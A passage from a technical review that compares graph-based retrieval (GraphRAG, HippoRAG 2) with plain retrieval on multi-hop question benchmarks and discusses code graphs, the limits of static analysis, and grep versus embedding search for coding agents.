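The better graph methods gained two to three points on the multi-hop sets and lost two to four on single-hop questions. The HippoRAG 2 paper had reported a small gain on Natural Questions, so whether the method helps there depends on the embedding model or another part of the setup. On MultiHop-RAG, almost all of the gain came from questions about the order of events. HippoRAG 2 and both community methods were worse than plain retrieval at recognizing unanswerable questions.

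A better graph increased the community method's overall advantage over plain retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, but also its disadvantage on questions with no answer. With Llama 3.1 70B answering, the method's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% when GPT-4o-mini built the graph to 75.1% when GPT-4o did, while its accuracy on questions with no answer fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Plain retrieval scored 65.8% overall and 91.4% on questions with no answer.

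The methods also succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only by the community method, and 11.6% only by plain retrieval. Giving the 70B model the results of both searches raised accuracy by 6.4% over the best single method.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines whether repeated search makes graphs unnecessary. It compares plain embedding search with five kinds of graph, using small Qwen2.5 models. With a single search, the best graph beat embedding search by an average of 27.2 points on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The lead was 26.6 points for two agents that searched repeatedly without special training and 25.6 points for agents trained to search. According to the abstract, repeated search narrows the gap, but it did so very little on these questions.

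A lead of this size is hard to reconcile with the two or three points Han and colleagues found. Plain search used a 2018 copy of all of Wikipedia, and if the graphs covered a smaller collection, they had far fewer distractors to exclude. The recall figures also raise doubts. On HotpotQA, the trained agents' recall was 81.7% with plain search and 83.5% with HippoRAG 2. They answered 34.8% of the questions correctly with plain search and 53.7% with HippoRAG 2, a difference of 19 points that finding more of the evidence cannot explain.

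Other results suggest that extracted relations may not be the useful part of a graph. *GraphContainer* (2026) compared graphs from LightRAG and HippoRAG with a graph that simply connects documents with similar embeddings. The simple graph gave the best answers overall on both datasets tested. *LinearRAG* (2025), which proposes a graph without extracted relations, reports that HippoRAG and LightRAG found somewhat more evidence than plain retrieval but also more irrelevant text. By its measure, between 37% and 55% of what the graph methods retrieved was relevant, compared with 63% for plain retrieval.

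### Code graphs

A program already states most of its links in a form that software can read. A parser divides each file into its imports, classes, functions and calls. The rules of the programming language then determine which definition each name refers to. For the larger version of the checkout program, the result might look like this:

```
checkout.py     imports    rules.py
ExemptRule      inherits   Rule
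total           calls      Rule.apply
Rule.apply      calls      Rule.rate or ExemptRule.rate
Rule.rate       calls      get_rate in pricing/regional.py
get_rate        opens      rates.json
```

The software builds the graph without a language model, so building it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. When a file changes, the software can parse it again and update the links that depend on it. Two research systems, RepoGraph and LocAgent, give coding agents such graphs. A code graph can be reused for every task in the repository, unlike the map an agent writes in RepoAnchor, which serves only one task.

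Code editors have long offered the same information through two commands. "Go to definition" leads from a use of a name to the code that defines it, and "find references" lists every place that uses a definition. Suppose a large repository has six functions called `get_rate`. A text search returns all six, while "go to definition" on the call in `rules.py` leads to the one in `pricing/regional.py`. "Find references" also handles renamed imports. If a file contains `from pricing import get_rate as r`, the command lists the later calls to `r()`, which a text search for `get_rate` misses.

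Agents could benefit from a code graph built in advance. In Sapunov's mapping test, even the most accurate agent missed nearly a third of the imports, which a parser can find directly.

### Links that static analysis misses

Three kinds of link are difficult or impossible to find without running the program:

- **Calls that depend on an object's type.** The graph above has to list two possible targets for `self.rate()`. In a large program, one call can have dozens of possible targets. Listing them all adds distractors, and listing only the most likely one can hide the right answer.
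- **Links through configuration.** The name `rates.json` appears in the code as ordinary text, so the software has to guess that it refers to a file. If the program reads the filename from a setting on the server, the repository may not contain the link at all.
- **Generated code.** Some programs create source files when a developer builds them. A graph made before that step has no nodes for the functions in those files.

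An agent that can run the program can fill in some of these links by observing what happens during the run. This complements the static graph, which shows what could happen.

### Text search or an index

Many coding agents work without a prepared index. They search with `grep`, which finds exact text, read the results and search again. This works better for code than for prose because a function usually has the same name wherever the program uses it. Once the agent has read `from pricing import get_rate`, it knows the exact text to search for next. `grep` always reads the current files, so its results stay up to date after the agent edits them. It also searches comments, settings and documentation that a code graph may omit.

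Li, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that solved about two thirds of SWE-bench Verified issues using only shell commands, though most of those issues need changes to only one file.

Embedding search helps most when the agent doesn't know the right name. A user might report that "customers in some regions pay too little tax", while the checkout program never uses the words "customer" or "tax". `grep` would find nothing until the agent guessed "rate". An embedding search could find `pricing/regional.py` from its meaning, but the system has to update the search index after every edit. Embedding search also missed more than half of the relevant excerpts in the SWE-QA test by Elkoussy and Perez, so it is better for finding a starting point than for replacing the work of tracing links.

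These results come from different tasks and models, so they don't show how much an index adds to an agent that already has `grep`. A direct test would run the same agent on the same issues with text search alone, then add embedding search and a code graph separately. It should include issues that describe a problem without naming any code, because text search is weakest on those. It should also measure the time and compute needed to keep each index up to date.
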